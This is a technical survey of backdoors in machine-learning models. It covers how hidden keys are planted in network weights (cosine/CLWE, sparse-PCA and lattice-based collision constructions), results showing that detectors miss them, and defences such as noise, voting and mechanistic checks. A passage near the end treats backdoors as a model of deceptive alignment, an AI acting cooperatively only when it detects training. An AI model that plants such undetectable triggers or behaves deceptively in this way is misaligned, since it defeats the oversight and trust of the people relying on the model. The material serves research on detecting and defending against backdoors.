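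Unlike a signature backdoor, this one is replicable. Every trigger is the original input plus the same vector, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it to flip the decision on any other application. They can also prove that the supplier cheated, because in an honest network the inner products of a given vector with all the gᵢ would almost never all be close to half-integers. Collins and colleagues add that a bank keeping records might notice the same offset in many unrelated applications, though they did not test this.

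A customer can avoid the backdoor by supplying the random numbers herself, or by having several parties generate them together so that no single party controls the result. If the supplier chose the random numbers, a proof that he ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data does not protect her, because he can plant the backdoor through those numbers while following the algorithm exactly.

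The theorem also covers very few of the networks people use, because it applies to a single hidden layer whose weights stay fixed during training. Most networks only start from random weights, and gradient descent then changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a pattern planted in the starting weights could survive training.

### An implementation in ordinary Python

In September 2026, Collins and colleagues published working code for the cosine construction that uses standard numerical libraries and no cryptographic software. Their main model has 64 input coordinates, 1,200 features and a key that uses 10 of the coordinates. It classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model trained on the same data.

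At first, the key flipped only 86.9% of predictions, because the inner products could miss the half-integers by up to a tenth and the errors added up to more than many inputs' margins. When Collins and colleagues reduced the tolerance to a thousandth, the rate rose to at least 99.8%. A random fake key flipped 48.9%, which they present as evidence that the backdoor responds only to the real key. This result also illustrates Christ and Gunn's point, because if random attempts are roughly independent, someone who tries ten of them will fail on only about one input in 800.

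They then compared the backdoored and clean models with six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, and found no significant differences. They repeated two of the tests at ten settings in which the key covered between 8% and 50% of the coordinates, and again found none. They had expected larger keys to be easier to detect, but the proof suggests they should be harder to detect, because a key with more coordinates corresponds to a CLWE secret in more dimensions.

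Passing these tests is weak evidence of security because the pancake distribution is designed to pass checks of this kind, such as whether individual weights follow a bell curve and whether any direction has unusual variance. Collins and colleagues compared two clean models and again found no differences. This shows that the tests rarely raise false alarms, but finding out whether they can detect anything would require running them on a badly hidden backdoor. The paper sometimes calls the weights statistically indistinguishable from clean ones, but the theorem guarantees only computational indistinguishability.

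Collins and colleagues show that the mechanism works as the theory predicts and that someone with ordinary programming skills can build it. They say they did not test whether CLWE is hard, and they do not claim that a key of 10 or even 40 coordinates is secure.

### Pre-trained image classifiers

Many companies download a finished model and never see its training. The weights of a trained model follow no known distribution, so an attacker cannot simply make them follow a bell curve. Two preprints from May 2026 try to extend the sparse PCA idea to such models.

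Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, solve the problem by adding the randomness themselves. Starting from a trained classifier, they optimise a faint pattern, at most 24 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, that makes the earlier layers send a signal along a secret sparse direction. They then change only the last fully connected layers, which turn features into a score for each class. They add normally distributed noise and a random multiple of the secret direction to selected columns of weights in these layers. The altered layers carry the signal to the attacker's chosen class.

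Choudhary and colleagues prove that if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one that received only the noise, except with an advantage that tends to zero as the layers grow wider. This holds even for an examiner who has the original weights. The result depends on treating the noise-only model as clean. They argue that small noise does not change the classifier's answers, so a sound detector has to classify the noise-only model as clean, and therefore the backdoored one too.

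Eggen and colleagues reasonably object that no training run produces weights with this kind of noise. A detector that flagged every model with added noise would catch this attack with few false alarms, because hardly anyone publishes such models. If the original is public, comparing the two files shows that someone has altered the weights, though not whether the alteration is harmless. Choudhary and colleagues also overstate one step when they write that the noise-only model agrees with the original on every input. Their lemma covers only inputs that the original classifies with enough margin, and in their experiments the two models agreed on between 97.2% and almost 100% of images.

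Experiments by Choudhary and colleagues on three architectures and three image collections raise a further doubt about the guarantee. The noise alone never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, but the backdoor lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 points on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. An examiner with the original model could often tell the two versions apart just by measuring their accuracy. Because this test is efficient, the layers were evidently too narrow, or the planted signal too strong, for the guarantee to have much effect. The test would work less well on vision transformers, which lost less than 1.5 points.

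No theorem covers how often the trigger works on real images. The trigger succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images, but on GTSRB traffic signs its average success rate ranged from 61% to 75%, with large differences between runs. Choudhary and colleagues also tried three existing detectors, which search for a change that sends many different inputs to the same class. For each detector, they subtracted the share of noise-only models it flagged from the share of backdoored models it flagged. This difference averaged 0.12, where 1 would be perfect detection. One detector reached 0.5 in two of the nine settings, and another mostly flagged either every model or none.

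Further training sometimes disables the backdoor. After 20 passes over a small set of clean images, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in two of the three CIFAR-10 models, but its success rate in the SVHN ResNet-18 fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

Eggen and colleagues hide a direction in the weights without adding noise. They insert an extra layer before the output layer, train the network normally, increase the variance of the extra layer's weights along one direction, and merge that layer into the output layer. They choose the direction that best separates the internal representations of two classes, rather than a random one, so that moving a representation along it changes the network's classification from, say, ship to truck.

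They acknowledge that they have not proved whether anyone can detect this. The sparse PCA argument does not apply, because trained weights are neither normally distributed nor independent and the key is not random. They concede that a capable examiner could estimate the key by looking for directions that separate classes, as they did. They conjecture that, for some choice of settings, no practical test would work, assuming the examiner cannot train comparable clean models of her own.

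In tests on ResNet18 and a vision transformer, using everyday photographs and three sets of medical images, the trigger succeeded in 85% to 100% of cases. Part of that success did not come from the backdoor, because the same trigger often worked on the clean model too. When the trigger was meant to make the transformer classify cars as trucks, it worked on 91% of images in the clean model and 95% in the backdoored one. For another pair of classes, two types of white blood cell, the figures were 0% and 89%. The best-known detector, Neural Cleanse, flagged none of the 16 class pairs. Pruning the network or limiting the size of its weights weakened the backdoor in some cases, once to a success rate of 35%, but did not remove it.

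All these defences are older than the attack. An examiner who knew the method would measure the variance of the weights along directions that separate pairs of classes. Eggen and colleagues expect this to fail as well, because trained weights already vary strongly along directions that matter for the task, so extra variance planted by an attacker would look learned. Proving this would require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

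## Backdoors that leave no statistical trace in the weights

An examiner with unlimited time could find the cosine backdoor. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues posted a construction whose backdoored networks are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones, so even an examiner with unlimited time could not reliably tell them apart. The cosine key flips the network's answer, whereas the new key lets its holder change the input and keep the output almost the same.

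### Changing the input and keeping the output

The construction suits networks that compute an embedding, a list of numbers that should place similar inputs close together. A bank might embed every loan application and flag any that lands near a known fraud. The network computes

F(x) = g(Ax),

where x is the input, A is a matrix of weights with m rows and n columns, and g stands for all the later layers. The honest trainer fills A with independent draws from the standard normal distribution and keeps it frozen while he trains g. Because m is much smaller than n, this first layer compresses the input.

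Random compression works because of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. If someone fixes a set of vectors and then draws A at random, Ax will very probably be close to √m times as long as x for every x in the set. The size of the set can be up to exponential in m. Random compression therefore scales the distances between ordinary inputs by roughly the same factor.

The lemma does not apply to the dishonest trainer because he chooses a vector and the matrix together. He picks a secret vector z whose n entries are all +1 or −1, and draws A so that Az is almost zero. To use the backdoor on an input x, he submits x + z. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, the later layers receive almost the same numbers as they would for x, and the output barely changes.

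Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use "sensitivity-based" for the usual adversarial examples, in which a small change flips the model's answer. In invariance-based examples, the change alters what a person sees but not the model's answer, as when someone alters a handwritten 3 until people read a 5 and the classifier still answers 3. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found such examples across various tasks and architectures. Bogdanov and colleagues define a collision as two different inputs with unusually close outputs, without reference to human judgement.

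A trainer could use collisions to make a system miss a match or report a false one, but the two inputs always differ by z or a multiple of it, and z looks like random noise. The trainer therefore could not make a picture of a boot collide with a picture of a shirt. Adding z once to an image with 256 brightness levels changes every pixel by one level, which nobody would notice and a good embedding should ignore anyway. Adding it a hundred times would hide the picture under noise and still leave the output almost unchanged.

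### Why others cannot find such a vector

If inputs could be any real numbers, anyone could find collisions, because the matrix has more columns than rows and linear algebra gives nonzero vectors that it sends exactly to zero. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, point out that it isn't enough to require only small entries, since an attacker can shrink her vector, or only whole numbers, since she can scale it up. The problem becomes hard when the entries must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

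The simplest case is a matrix with one row, which is a list of n random numbers. The task is to give each number a plus or minus sign so that they add up to nearly zero. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose the signs, and the totals fall in a fairly narrow range, so some of them come within about 2⁻ⁿ of zero, but finding one is hard. The best known efficient method, which Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published in 1982, repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. Starting from 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, it produces 6, 5, 4, 1, then 4, 1, 1, then 3, 1, and finally 2, even though 8 + 7 − 6 − 5 − 4 = 0.

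When A has m rows, the same choice of signs z must make every entry of Az small. Some choices bring every entry down to about √n · 2^(−n/m), but the best efficient algorithms reach only about √m. For n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, a random choice of signs gives entries of around 1,000, the algorithms give around 32, and the best choices give about 10⁻²⁹⁸.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that efficient algorithms cannot do much better if worst-case lattice problems are hard. Their reduction uses a sign-finding algorithm to find short vectors in any given lattice:

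1. Draw n random vectors from a normal distribution so wide that their positions within the lattice's repeating cell look uniformly random.
2. Write these positions as coordinates. They form a random matrix that no longer depends on which lattice it came from.
3. Run the sign-finding algorithm on this matrix. The positions, added up with the signs it returns, almost cancel.
4. Add up the original vectors with the same signs. The total is very close to a lattice point, and correcting the small discrepancy gives a lattice vector shorter than the ones that described the lattice at the start.

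The proof requires the number of columns to grow faster than the number of rows. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open the case where the ratio of columns to rows stays fixed.

### How the trainer plants the vector

The trainer has an easier task because he chooses z first. For each row he draws n honest random numbers r, adds them up with the signs of z, and gets a total of about √n in size. He also draws a target b extremely close to zero. He then replaces the row with

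a = r − ((r·z − b)/n) · z,

which makes the total exactly b. With a million columns, this changes each weight by about 0.001. He trains the later layers as an honest trainer would, on the same data and with the same method.

The resulting matrix does not have quite the same distribution as an honest random matrix. The trainer first picks a sign vector and then a matrix that sends it almost to zero, so matrices that do this to many sign vectors come up too often. In the same way, picking a family by picking a random child selects large families too often. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a matrix's probability is off by a factor of exactly the number of sign vectors the matrix sends almost to zero, divided by the average number for an honest random matrix.

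If every matrix had the same number of such vectors, the error would vanish. In the hash functions that cryptographers use, algebraic symmetry makes these numbers equal or nearly equal. A neural network uses real numbers and lacks this symmetry, so Bogdanov and colleagues had to bound the variation in the number of vectors another way.

The distance between the planted and honest distributions can be estimated by comparing pairs of sign vectors. If two vectors agree in exactly half their entries, the matrix's results on them are independent. Two random sign vectors with a million entries miss this balance by about one part in a thousand. If one qualifies, the other is therefore slightly more likely to qualify too, by about half a millionth for each row, or one part in 2,000 over 1,000 rows. Pairs that agree almost everywhere are strongly linked, but there are too few of them to matter. For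 m rows and n entries, the excess is roughly m/(2n), and the distance between the two distributions is of the order of its square root.

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) had used a similar argument in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, which studied matrices of +1s and −1s whose number of rows is a fixed fraction of the number of columns. They proved that any property that almost never occurs in random matrices almost never occurs in planted ones either. This rules out a test that almost always tells the two kinds of matrix apart, but not one that is right 80% of the time.

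### What the theorem guarantees

Total variation distance measures how well the best possible test could do. It is the largest difference, over all yes-or-no tests, between the probability of a yes on a backdoored network and on an honest one. The strength of the backdoor is a ratio. Its numerator is the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can produce between two different inputs, and its denominator is the largest difference the trainer gets by adding z. Up to constants and logarithms, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that

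- the total variation distance is at most √(m/n), even for an examiner who sees every weight, and
- the strength is at least 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β), where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

The first guarantee and the trainer's ability to produce collisions need no unproven assumption. Only the claim that nobody else can produce collisions relies on lattice problems being hard. An outsider with unlimited time could try every sign vector and do as well as the trainer.

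The theorem requires three conditions. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses its input. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values. The later layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they neither stretch nor shrink any distance by more than a fixed factor.

The third constraint rules out ordinary ReLUs, which erase the differences between negative numbers, so the network has to use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. It also rules out a normal classifier with ten classes, because no later layer can have fewer outputs than inputs. The constraint ensures that any collision comes from the first layer, where the lattice argument applies. Without it, the trainer could still plant z undetected and use it, provided the later layers don't stretch distances too much, but outsiders might find equally good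 collisions in the later layers.

The two sizes below show how much the guarantee depends on compression.

| | n = 1,000,000, m = 1,000 | n = 784, m = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, √(m/n) | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Strength, 2^(n/m) | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 8 |
| Factor √(nm) that reduces the strength | about 32,000 | about 450 |

If the large network were equally likely to be honest or backdoored, an examiner would be right about which it was at most about 52% of the time. Thirty layers of leaky ReLUs could reduce the strength by a factor of up to 100³⁰, or about 2²⁰⁰, but it would still be enormous. Bogdanov and colleagues built a network of the smaller size as a demonstration. At that size, the distance allows a test that is right almost 80% of the time, and dividing 8 by 450 leaves no guaranteed strength.

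The figure of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ also assumes weights with about a thousand binary digits, which the proof permits. Networks usually store weights in 32 bits or fewer. Rounding a million weights to 32 bits shifts each entry of Az by roughly 0.00002, far more than a planted value of 10⁻²⁹⁸. The trainer's collisions would then still be about a million times closer than those of the best known algorithms.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the bound on the distance is nearly exact, because a simple test achieves it up to a logarithmic factor. Planting removes the part of each row that lies along z, so the row's squared length falls by about 1. An examiner can add up the squares of all the weights and check whether the total is too low. In the large network, the total without planting is a billion, with a standard deviation of about 45,000, and planting lowers it by 1,000. This test would raise her chance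 of being right from 50% to about 50.4%. She would need around 18,000 networks from the same supplier, each with its own planted matrix, before the combined shortfall reached three standard deviations. The advantage shrinks as n/m grows, but it is not negligible in the cryptographers' sense.

### Tests on clothing images and small matrices

Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. They froze the network's 256-by-784 first layer and added a penalty that kept the later layers close to distance-preserving. A linear classifier applied to the embedding labelled about 89% of the test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The constraints therefore still allow useful learning, at least on an easy task.

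To make the backdoor's effect visible, they added a scaled-up z to the images. They first made all the images greyer to keep every pixel in range, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. The embedding of an altered ankle boot was much closer to the original's than another boot's was. They did not calculate the total variation distance for this network.

In a second set of experiments, Bogdanov and colleagues measured how hard it is to find a vector that rivals the one the trainer planted. They planted a vector in single matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, then ran three search algorithms. The first picks the shortest column. The second goes through the columns in turn and chooses each sign to keep the running total short. The third finds a real-valued vector that the matrix sends to zero, then rounds it.

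| Rows | Planted | Shortest column | Sign by sign | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector beat the best rival by a factor of between 190 and 390 million. The theorem doesn't cover a backdoor this strong, because with 100 columns and 10 rows it only allows a strength of about 2¹⁰. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that backdoored and honest matrices are no longer statistically close at this strength. By their formula for the average number of suitable vectors, the chance that an honest matrix of this size contains such a vector is less than one in 10⁷⁰, so anyone who found z would know that somebody had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect the backdoor, but they leave the question open.

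The evidence that z is hard to recover is thin. If Az is very small, z stands out as an unusually short vector in a certain lattice, and LLL, the classic algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, might recover it. In tests on matrices with up to 50 columns, LLL failed as long as Az was not too small. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger matrices, but an examiner could run it with higher numerical precision or use the stronger algorithms that cryptanalysts have developed since.

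In the reported experiments, every row of a backdoored matrix also passed a standard test for a normal distribution. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because planting it barely changes any individual weight. The planted vector consisted entirely of +1s, so the weights in every row should have summed to almost exactly zero. The test missed this pattern, though an examiner could have found it by adding up the rows. A real attacker would avoid it by using random signs.

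### Collisions in honest networks

The theorem also implies that almost every network that nobody has tampered with has many suitable vectors. If a vector counts as suitable when every entry of Az is smaller than 2.5 · √n · 2^(−n/m), a random sign vector is suitable with probability about 2^(m−n), so an honest matrix has about 2^m suitable vectors on average. For m = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, that is 2^1,000 of the 2^1,000,000 possible sign vectors. The proof of undetectability shows that almost every honest matrix has close to the average number.

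An honest network of this kind therefore has many vectors that would work as backdoor keys on every input, just as the planted one does. The dishonest trainer's only advantage is that he knows one of them. Bogdanov and colleagues stress this point, and consider it remarkable that a natural building block of machine learning contains a cryptographically hard problem even though nobody designed it to. The hardness comes from the random first layer, and the theorem does not show that training creates similar hardness.

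The difficulty of finding collisions can also be useful. Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) round the output of such a matrix to get a hash function that compresses images and roughly preserves the distances between them. Some pairs of images must violate the distance guarantee, but no efficient attacker can find such a pair, even if she knows the matrix.

### What a reader can conclude from the weights

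For these networks, even a complete decompilation doesn't reveal whether the trainer has a backdoor. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers, and that description is correct and complete whether or not the trainer knows a suitable vector. In principle, an honest trainer and a dishonest one could deliver identical files. The same was true of the firm that added a product-checking branch to every model, but that firm had to insert the branch. Here, the honest procedure unintentionally produces networks that anyone who knows a suitable vector can exploit.

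Knowing z does not shorten the description of the weights, because z takes about as many bits to write down as it saves. It takes n bits, one for each sign, and saves about n/m bits for each of the m rows, because it fixes the row's signed total far more precisely than chance would. But in the small experiments, z takes 100 bits to write down and saves about 33 bits in each of 10 rows, so the weights do contain evidence of planting.

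If somebody broke the lattice assumption, anyone could find colliding inputs, not just the trainer. But an examiner who found a suitable vector still could not tell whether the trainer had planted one, because honestly trained networks have such vectors too. With the computational backdoors, breaking the assumption would reveal that the trainer had planted a backdoor.

Evidence that a backdoor was planted can come only from outside the file. If lattice problems are hard, a person who produces a suitable vector z almost certainly helped generate the matrix. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could use this to prove that a model is his. Anyone could check his claim by comparing the network's outputs on z and on an input of all zeros. Publishing z would let others reuse the proof, so the researchers propose a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker without revealing z. An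 attacker also risks exposing his key whenever he uses his backdoor, because a single before-and-after pair reveals it, as with the cosine backdoor.

A customer can also disable the backdoor without detecting it. If she adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to every weight in the large network's first layer, the entries of Az rise from almost zero to about 30, which is about as small as an outsider can make them with known algorithms. The first layer's outputs change by only about 3%. The noisy matrix has its own suitable vectors, but the trainer doesn't know any of them.

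## Judging one input at a time instead of the whole network

A customer can disable the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues by adding a little noise, without learning whether it was there. Similarly, a bank does not need to know whether its supplier cheated if it can recognise a fraudulent application when it arrives, or still answer it correctly.

Recognising a trigger can be much easier than finding one. Nobody can write a valid signature without the signing key, but when a customer submits an application that carries one, an examiner who can locate the verifier only has to run it and see it accept. The undetectability theorems do not rule this out, because they concern an examiner who has the model but no trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) asks when a defender can recognise triggers without knowing in advance what kind of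 backdoor to expect.

### A game between attacker and defender

They define success through a game about a class of functions, such as all networks with a certain architecture. Each function gives every n-bit input the label 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
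2. Chance draws an input x* from D, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give x* a different label than f does, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*. She then accepts or rejects.

The defender wins if she accepts the clean pair or rejects the backdoored one, so guessing wins half the time. She has the full description of the function she received and can run it on more inputs drawn from D, but she never sees the other function. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

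In the loan example, the supplier learns which applicant has paid him and alters the finished model so that this applicant gets a loan. The trigger in the game is therefore an ordinary application, whereas in the constructions described so far the supplier keeps the model fixed and alters the application. The game does not directly cover applications that contain a signature or a cosine key, because such inputs practically never occur in ordinary data.

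Defense can become impossible if the attacker sees x* before choosing f. Suppose the class consists of all functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on every other, and D makes all inputs equally likely. The attacker could then pick as f the function that outputs 1 on x*, and as f* the function that outputs 1 on some other random input. This choice is valid because the two functions disagree on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs, including x*. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input, so she can only guess.

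The attacker cheated here by removing a special case from the original function. In the real game he must commit to f before x* is chosen at random, so f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*. The only function in the class that disagrees with f there is the one that outputs 1 on x*, so the defender can reject whenever the function she receives outputs 1 on the input she is given. She is wrong only if f itself outputs 1 on that input, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

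### What a defender with unlimited time can achieve

If the defender has unlimited time, her chances depend on ε and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if, for every way of labelling its inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension 1, because any single input can get either label, but no function in the class labels two inputs 1. A class whose functions can be described in k bits contains at most 2ᵏ functions, so its VC dimension is at most k. For example, networks with 31,250 weights of 32 bits each have a VC dimension of at most a million.

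Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof shows that the defender's probability of losing is between ½(d − 1)ε and 15dε, as long as 15dε is below one half. With d = 10⁶ and a backdoor that changes one input in 10⁹, she loses between 0.05% and 1.5% of games. If the backdoor changes one input in a million, the guarantee disappears.

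The attacker can reach the lower figure by using d inputs that the class shatters. He gives all but one of them probability ε each, gives the last one the remaining probability, and labels the rare inputs at random. If the trigger is a rare input, he flips only its label, which he can do because the class contains every labelling of these inputs. The labelling is still random, so the defender has no evidence of whether he flipped a label. In the example, a random input is rare with probability 0.001, and when it is, she loses half the time.

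The defender predicts the original function's output on the input and compares it with the output of the function she received. To make the prediction, she draws a sample of inputs from D, labels them with the function she received, and applies an algorithm that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 labelled examples, the algorithm mislabels a new random input with probability at most d/m. If f and f* agree on every input in the sample, the labels are the same as f's, and the backdoor cannot affect the prediction.

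The sample has to be large enough for accurate predictions but small enough to usually avoid tampered inputs. With m ≈ 1/(5ε), or 200 million in the example, it includes a tampered input at most a fifth of the time. Repeating the procedure with many independent samples and taking a majority vote almost eliminates this risk. The other risk is that the prediction algorithm is wrong about x* even with clean samples. On average 0.5% of its predictions are wrong, so at most 2% of triggers get wrong predictions a quarter of the time or more. When the defender receives the clean pair, the chance of a wrong majority is at most 1%. Averaging the two cases gives the 1.5% above.

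The proof needs the random trigger at this point because the prediction algorithm's error rate is an average over D, and an attacker who could choose x* freely would choose an input that the algorithm gets wrong.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that involves no relearning. The defender picks a random function from the class, with functions close to the received one much more likely, and checks whether the two agree on the input. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but one draw is enough. For a neural network, the defender might approximate this draw by adding random noise to the weights.

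### Defenders with limited time

The voting method takes exponential time because the prediction algorithm does. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method achieves any desired confidence whenever ε is smaller than one over some polynomial.

Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender replaces the slow prediction algorithm with the learning algorithm and takes the vote as before. For 99% confidence, she trains 922 substitute models in the proof, using inputs labelled by the suspect model, and each substitute is wrong on at most one input in 1,200. The substitutes don't depend on the input under examination, so she can reuse them. But their majority vote is then itself a clean model, which she could use in place of the supplier's.

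The converse fails, because a class can be defendable without being learnable. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are all chosen at random. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class, because such an algorithm can output only a limited number of answers, and a typical random function disagrees with all of them on about half of all inputs. But any two functions in the class also disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose and the defender can always accept. To make the example less trivial, Christiano and colleagues allow each function one exception, written openly in its description. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, and the defender catches it by checking whether the input is the listed exception.

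These examples depend on an idealised random function that every program can query. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function would also work. They know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though they suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. These circuits are not efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard, but nobody knows whether they are defendable.

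Defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose output bits look random. For any input x*, the owner of the key K can make a punctured key that computes the function everywhere except at x*. The bit at x* still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key.

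The attacker's original function f is the obfuscated program that computes the keyed function with K. When he learns x*, he writes a program that uses the punctured key on every other input and outputs a stored bit, the opposite of f(x*), on x*. He obfuscates this program to get f*, which differs from f only at x*.

The argument that the defender cannot tell the two cases apart uses a third program, which is like f* but stores the correct bit. This program computes the same function as f, so after padding to equal size, iO makes the two indistinguishable to an efficient defender, even one who knows x*. Replacing the correct bit with its opposite gives f*, and the defender cannot detect this change either, because each bit looks random to someone who has only the punctured key. An efficient defender who has the complete program and the trigger can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

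The same game would be easy with unlimited computing time. If inputs have 128 bits and circuit descriptions have a million bits, the bound 15dε is below 10⁻³¹, so the voting method would almost never fail. The only obstacle to recognising the trigger is the amount of computation required.

The theorem rules out any defence that works for every circuit. It has little bearing on a loan model, because the labels of the attacker's original function look random, which would make it useless to a bank. The result also depends on the defender knowing nothing about how the program was made. As Christiano and colleagues note, anyone with the original key K could compute the correct bit for the input and compare it with the program's output.

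### Following one input through the model

Decision trees have a defence that needs neither learning nor additional inputs. A decision tree reads one bit of the input, goes left or right depending on its value, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. The defender runs the tree once on the input she received, counts how many different bits it reads, and rejects the input if there are too many.

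The method assumes that all inputs are equally likely, so a random input reaches a leaf whose path tests k different bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a target failure rate of 1%, the defender rejects if the probability of reaching the input's leaf is at most 0.01/1,000, which means the path tests at least 17 different bits. The clean tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, which together receive at most 1% of random inputs, so she rarely rejects a clean pair.

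A backdoor has to use a deep leaf. Any input that agrees with x* on every bit that either tree reads when it processes x* gets the same output as x* from each tree, so the two trees disagree on that input too. If the paths x* takes through both trees were short, many inputs would agree with x* on those bits, and the backdoor would change more inputs than ε allows. The path in the original tree is almost always short because x* is a random input, so the path in the backdoored tree must be long. In the example, this holds for backdoors that change fewer than one input in 10¹⁰.

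The argument fails if the bits are strongly correlated, as the entries of real loan applications are. Ordinary applicants could then regularly reach a deep leaf, so counting its depth would not show whether it is rare.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way the function computes its answer on the input in question, as this one does. It is hard to extend the idea even to Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with "and" and "or". An obvious approach is to look at the values that arrive at each gate and flag an input that produces a combination rarely seen on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats it. For four bits, the original and backdoored formulas are

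- f = x₄ and x₃, and
- f* = (((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂) or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃.

Multiplying out f* gives "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₄ and x₃)", so the two formulas differ only on the input 1110. Read's formula extends in the same pattern to any number of bits n, and every gate in it receives every combination of values with probability at least one eighth. The trigger therefore gives no gate an unusual combination of values. In the multiplied-out version, the backdoor is a separate term that is true for only one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, or about one in 550 billion with 40 bits.

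A defender who first rewrote the formula would catch this backdoor, and Christiano and colleagues suggest a defence of that kind. A simplified description of the whole formula would therefore help her more than a complete account of what each gate does. In general, she cannot count on finding such a description, because iO turns formulas into equivalent programs that no efficient method can simplify to reveal a stored exception.

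Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to behave cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because their triggers are random, and nothing forces a deceptive system to misbehave on randomly drawn inputs. They also distrust the voting method as a defence against deceptive alignment, because it relearns the function by a process similar to the one that produced the problem. A mechanistic defence might instead detect that part of the model is active on a given input but idle on most others, though they have few examples of such defences. Developers would have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they know how they trained the system.

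### Averaging over nearby inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a defence in 2022 that uses a model's outputs without examining its weights. A user who doesn't trust a model h makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs h on them and averages the outputs. A trigger that relies on a small, exact change to the input then has little effect, because the noisy copies look much the same with or without the change.

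Suppose the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise on each coordinate is normal with standard deviation σ. The averaged model h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

for any inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. This holds however maliciously the supplier built h. Averaging can make the model less accurate, though. If the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d for inputs with d coordinates. The user can also measure the loss of accuracy on test data, so she doesn't have to trust these assumptions.

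The number of evaluations needed to estimate the average doesn't depend on the size of the input. By the paper's bound, about 1,060 evaluations are enough to get within 0.1 of the true average 99% of the time.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with L = d^(−3/4) and σ = εd^(1/4), where ε is the original model's average error. The averaged model then has an average error of at most 3ε, and its output changes by at most a quarter for input changes of length up to about εd^(1/4)/15. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this length is 0.065, while the cosine backdoor's key has length 20, about 300 times as much. If the inputs are bits and ε is still 0.1, the guarantee covers a single flipped bit only when the input has more than about 560 million bits.

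More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate, so the user has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows the noise level σ can make changes larger than the noise protects against. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the attacker can encode the signature with an error-correcting code, which lets the verifier recover it from a noisy copy.

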